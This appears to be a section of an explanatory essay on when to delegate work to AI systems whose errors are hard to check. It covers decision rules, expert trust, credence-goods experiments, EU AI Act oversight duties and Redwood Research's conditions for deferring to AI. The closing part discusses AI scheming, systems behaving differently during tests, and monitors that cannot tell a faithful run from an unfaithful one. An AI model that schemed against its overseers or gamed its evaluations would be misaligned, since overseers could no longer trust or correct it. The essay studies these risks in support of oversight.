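Even a well-run test may leave the error rate uncertain. The overseer still has to decide whether to delegate, and can sometimes do so without a better estimate.

### When the error rate is only a range

Suppose a company saves $2,000 each time an AI system does a job, and each undetected error costs it $10,000. If a share *p* of the work it accepts is wrong, then on average

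gain per job = $2,000 − *p* × $10,000.

The company breaks even when *p* is 20%. If it knows only that a reviewer flags 10% of the work, anywhere from 0 to 22% of the accepted work could be wrong, as the earlier table showed. Delegating could then gain the company up to $2,000 per job or lose it up to $200, so the company can't tell from the flag rate alone whether delegating is worthwhile.

Different rules for deciding under uncertainty give different answers here. A company that wants to limit its worst possible loss should decline, because delegating could lose $200 per job. A company that wants to avoid large regrets should delegate, because delegating by mistake costs at most $200 per job, while declining by mistake forgoes up to $2,000. The company could also assume that every rate from 0 to 22% is equally likely, which gives delegating an average gain of $900 per job, but it has no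 evidence for that assumption.

The company can avoid this choice by reducing what an error costs. At the worst rate, delegating pays as long as an error costs less than about $9,000 ($2,000 ÷ 0.22). If the job is approving invoices, the company could hold each payment for 30 days and cancel any that turn out to be wrong. This helps only if someone notices the error in time. If cancelling a payment cuts the cost of an error from $10,000 to $1,000, someone has to notice at least one error in nine within the 30 days to bring the average cost down to $9,000. The company could also limit the size of each payment, which limits the loss from an error even if nobody notices it.

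The 22% maximum holds only if the reviewer catches at least 30% of the errors. If the reviewer caught only 20%, the same flags could mean that about 40% of the accepted work was wrong, and an error would have to cost less than about $5,000.

The calculation also leaves out the mistakes people make. If the employees who would otherwise do the work get 5% of jobs wrong, and each mistake costs the same, delegating avoids an average loss of $500 per job. The break-even error rate then rises to 25%, so the company should delegate even at an error rate of 22%.

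An average can hide the risk of many errors happening at once. If the system misreads one new type of invoice, the company might see no errors for months and then have 220 in a week, which would cost it $2.2 million. If the company couldn't survive that loss, it should worry about it more than about its average gain.

### Starting small, narrowing the task or paying for a check

The company could also rely on the system in stages, as Utah's prescribing pilot does. If it starts with 50 jobs, its average loss at the worst rate is $10,000 in total. But a lack of complaints about those 50 jobs is evidence that the system works only if someone would have noticed errors before the next stage.

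With an AI agent that works through many steps, the overseer must also decide how long to let it run between checks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give a formula for this. If each step has at least a probability *r* of being right when the earlier steps were right, the chance that *L* steps in a row are right is at least *r*^*L*. To keep that figure at or above a target *t*, the overseer can allow at most

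*L* = ln *t* ÷ ln *r* steps, rounded down.

With a target of 50%, that is 13 steps if *r* is 95% and 68 if it is 99%, so a small uncertainty about *r* makes a large difference. The quality of the checks matters even more. For a 100-step task with a check at least every 13 steps, the formula gives a risk of at most 3.8% that at least one check leaves an error in place, if each check has a 99% chance of correcting an error. If that chance is 30%, the upper limit is 96%, which is almost no guarantee. Li and colleagues also recommend a check before any serious irreversible action, such as deleting a database.

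Narrowing the task can remove the most harmful errors. The clinic with the Somali leaflets could let its AI system translate opening hours and directions, and pay a translator for anything that mentions a dose. The clinic would save less money, but a mistake by the system would lead to a wasted trip rather than an overdose.

An outside check, such as a laboratory test or an independent expert, can make delegation worthwhile across the whole range of error rates. Suppose a check costs $300 per job, catches 80% of the errors and raises no false alarms. Even with 22% of the work wrong, the company would gain about $900 per job after giving up the savings on rejected jobs. Learning only the error rate is worth much less, about $9 per job if every rate from 0 to 22% is equally likely. There is then a 1 in 11 chance that the rate is above 20%, in which case stopping would save an average of $100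 per job.

Sometimes it is best not to delegate a task to an AI. A layperson with five prescriptions shouldn't rely on a chatbot's answer alone. A mistake could be fatal, and a pharmacist is easy to ask, although the layperson can't judge the pharmacist's answer either.

### How people choose experts they can't judge

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five sources of evidence: how the experts argue, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

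A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's technical claims are true, but may notice when one of two experts answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first has greater expertise, although a skilled debater can appear better informed than they are.

Agreement helps only if the experts are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A novice who thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false should raise its probability to 80% when this expert endorses it. If a second, equally good expert reaches the same conclusion separately, the probability rises to 94%. But if the second expert always repeats the first, it stays at 80%, no matter how many others do the same.

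A source's interests are often easier to discover than its errors. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Most people can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly makes such predictions correctly demonstrates their expertise to people who don't share it. That expert can then vouch for others, including the people they train.

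Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that novices would need expertise to apply Goldman's criteria well. In a dispute about climate science, for example, a well-prepared industry spokesperson may argue more smoothly than a real expert. Scientists also have good reasons to rely on each other's work, and it takes knowledge of the field to tell reasonable reliance from groupthink. Levy accepts that people use the criteria, but thinks they only use them to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so someone who starts by trusting the wrong people will apply them badly.

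This objection seems strong against judging experts by their arguments or by how many others agree with them. It is weaker against judging them by their record of predicting visible outcomes, since people can see an eclipse without knowing astronomy. But people can check an eclipse forecast by waiting, so a good record of such forecasts is only indirect evidence about questions whose answers never become visible.

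Most of the evidence Goldman describes is weaker for AI systems. A model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer, and several models may give the same answer because they share errors. An exam score is a kind of credential, but a model's score on a medical exam is weaker evidence than a doctor's because the doctor, unlike the model, has usually also treated patients under supervision. The company selling the model has an interest in making it look reliable. Track records are more promising. Thousands of people can use the same version of a system, so its record can grow much faster than one doctor's, but someone still has to find out which answers were right.

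### Liability, verifiability, reputation and competition

An expert may also know the right answer but not give it. Stuhlmüller, the founder of the research organisation Ought, treats delegating to people and to machine learning systems as partly the same problem. In one example, someone is deciding whether to have laser eye surgery, and the available experts care only about their payment or, if they are machines, are trained only to maximise a score. The person can't check the recommendation or all the reasoning behind it, so the payment or score has to be set up to reward helpful advice.

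Economists study this problem in markets for credence goods, such as car repairs, which buyers may be unable to judge even after buying them. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) tested four possible protections by having 936 students play buyers and sellers for 16 rounds.

In each round, a buyer had a problem that was equally likely to need a cheap service or an expensive one, and didn't know which. The seller advertised a price for each service. If the buyer agreed to trade, the seller learned what the buyer needed, then chose which service to provide and which price to charge. A good enough service was worth 10 points to the buyer and an inadequate one was worth nothing. The cheap service cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one cost 6. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points.

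The researchers tested every combination of these protections:

- Liability meant that the seller had to provide a service good enough to solve the problem.
- Verifiability meant that the seller had to charge for the service actually provided.
- Reputation meant that buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- Competition meant that buyers could choose among four sellers.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from trade the participants achieved.

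| | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Reputation and competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither liability nor verifiability | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Economic theory predicted that verifiability would work as well as liability, but on its own it had no clear effect. Without any protection, 53% of the buyers who needed the expensive service and traded got the cheap one. With verifiability alone, 60% did, and the difference could be due to chance. Sellers in that condition usually advertised prices that made the cheap service more profitable. Dulleck and Kerschbamer had earlier suggested asking a mechanic for the old part, which is a form of verifiability. The 2011 paper concludes that this can't be an effective remedy.

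Without other protections, competition lowered the average price from 7.1 to 5.4 points and raised the share of buyers who traded from 45% to 73%, but buyers didn't get better service. Reputation raised the share from 45% to 63%, also without better service, so it may have made buyers too trusting. Even with no protections, 27% of sellers were honest and provided the right service in every round.

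The experiment probably makes liability look easier than it is. The rules prevented sellers from providing an inadequate service, so no buyer had to prove anything. Dulleck and colleagues point out that real liability requires an outcome that a court can verify. Buyers also learned after each round whether the service had been good enough. When it hadn't, 32% traded in the next round, compared with 57% when it had. Someone who never finds out that a service was inadequate can't respond this way.

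### Which protections work with AI systems

The company behind an AI system is liable for it. Li and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger they could claim a discounted fare after the trip, which the airline didn't allow. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In this case, people could compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's policy.

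In the earlier example, the supplier of the AI system could agree to pay half the cost of any error the company can prove. If the company can prove half of the errors, its average cost per error falls from $10,000 to $7,500, and delegating is worthwhile even when 22% of the accepted work is wrong. If the company can't prove any, the promise is worthless. Liability therefore helps more with errors that eventually cause visible harm than with errors that go unnoticed.

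Verifiability is easier to arrange with AI agents than with people because software can record every step, but the experiment suggests that verifiability won't be enough. A record can show that an agent ran the analysis the customer paid for, but not that it was the right analysis, just as seeing the old car part doesn't show the customer that the car needed a new one.

Reputation could work better than it did in the experiment, where buyers knew only their own history with a seller. Customers of an AI company could pool their records of errors. But they can record only the errors they discover, so a system whose mistakes are hard to notice would earn a good reputation. Competition should make AI systems cheaper, but if customers can't recognise better work, companies have little reason to spend money on providing it.

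These protections also work by changing the company's incentives, but the company may not know how to fix the problem. A dishonest seller in the experiment could provide the right service as soon as doing so became profitable. But a developer that faces large penalties for wrong medical advice may still be unable to tell which answers are wrong. It could respond by raising the price or refusing to offer medical advice.

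### What the EU's AI Act asks of a human overseer

The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include some systems for employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The purpose of this oversight, as quoted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

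According to copies of the text from Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, and the unofficial *EU AI Act Implementation Guide*, the system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
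- stop it safely.

Organisations that use the system must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, as *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the 2027 date. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out and the rest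 were still in development.

Someone who can't judge an AI system's output can still meet many of these requirements, but they have no good basis for deciding when to override that output. Suppose a recruiter uses a system that scores 500 job applicants. The recruiter can learn that a score of 80 means the top fifth of applicants, know the system's published error rate, guard against trusting it too much, and switch it off. They can also override any score, but if they can't tell which are wrong, they may replace correct scores with wrong ones.

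On a literal reading, this recruiter could satisfy most of the list, which requires the ability to interpret and override the output but not to recognise every error. Monitoring for problems would be harder. The recruiter might notice that the system had stopped working or had given everyone the same score, but not that it consistently underrated good applicants from one profession. On a stricter reading, "effective" oversight requires someone who can prevent such errors, which this recruiter can't do alone. Courts haven't had a chance to choose between these readings because the duties don't apply yet. The stricter one seems closer to the law's purpose, and an organisation could meet it by adding outside checks, such as regular audits comparing the scores with how well people did after being hired.

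Li and colleagues similarly argue that the requirements work only if overseers have the information and powers they need. Otherwise, overseers may take the blame for failures they could not realistically prevent. A person who approves everything also adds little safety. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

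### Whether to defer to AI on work nobody can check

The hardest decisions concern work that no expert can judge well, such as conceptual research on how to make more capable AI systems safe. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, deferring means letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing safe successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. The post argues that avoiding this will become increasingly impractical as AI systems become more capable. It sets these conditions for deferring safely:

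- The AI systems aren't scheming, meaning secretly working against the people they serve.
- They do good work on messy, conceptual tasks even where people can't check the results.
- They make good judgements where feedback is poor or absent, including about strategy and when to advance AI capabilities.
- They remain correctable by people, who keep control of long-term decisions about values, such as how to govern the world.

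Redwood Research recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, which probably means systems that think no better than top human experts. Such systems are easier for people to oversee and less likely to scheme, and they could still work more than 30 times faster than a person.

The first systems would not have to be perfect. If they were good enough, they could make their successors more trustworthy, and those could do the same for the next generation. The post's author thinks that if this process starts well, it has perhaps more than a 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month, over other dangers. The estimate depends heavily on that good start, and people might not know whether it had happened because they can't effectively check the work of making a successor trustworthy. The post mostly sets aside scheming and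 the possibility that systems behave differently during tests. It also says that deferring in a rush poses huge risks and that more time for safety research would be much better.

Li and colleagues argue that human judgement must remain the "anchor" of any AI system that serves people. An anchor is a point where outside information or human-approved standards enter the system. Their argument begins with a proof about two runs of a system that leave identical records, although the system kept to its goal in only one. A monitor that reads only the record must give both runs the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same record won't help. Similarly, a reference to an invented paper can look exactly like a reference to a real one, and only a search outside the document can tell them apart. Li and colleagues cite an audit that found a reference to a nonexistent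 work in about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026.

The proof shows that some checks need outside information, but not that a person has to supply it. A program could find it by searching a library catalogue, for example. Li and colleagues accept this and would automate routine checking wherever automation has proved reliable. They argue that human judgement is needed as a matter of authority, because if a system exists to serve people's purposes, people or their institutions must decide what those purposes are and when to change them.

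Redwood Research also wants people to keep that authority, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. But people may not be able to use it well when they can't judge the work. Suppose an AI system produces 500 pages of argument that its successor is safe, and a human committee approves them without being able to tell whether the argument is sound. The committee had the power to refuse, but its approval is no evidence that the successor is safe. By Li and colleagues' own standard, a sign-off counts only if the person giving it has adequate evidence, time and power to act. Redwood Research proposes making the AI systems trustworthy enough before relying on them, but this requires evidence that may be just as hard to get.

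The company with the $10,000 errors could limit its losses, or decline to delegate and lose nothing. Developers deciding whether to defer to a very capable AI system may have neither option, because losing control of it might be irreversible and declining to defer has its own risks if other developers go ahead. If the chance of disaster were between 5% and 40% with deferring and between 10% and 30% without it, developers couldn't tell from those ranges which choice was safer.

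People can, however, defer to AI systems on some tasks and not others. Redwood Research expects people to defer on particular tasks well before they defer on everything. It suggests that people could keep making strategic decisions until later systems are good enough to make them. For example, an AI system might run experiments whose results people can reproduce, while people still decide which safety arguments to accept. This gives researchers more time to improve the checks on conceptual work, although they may come under pressure to delegate that work too if they become much slower than the AI systems.
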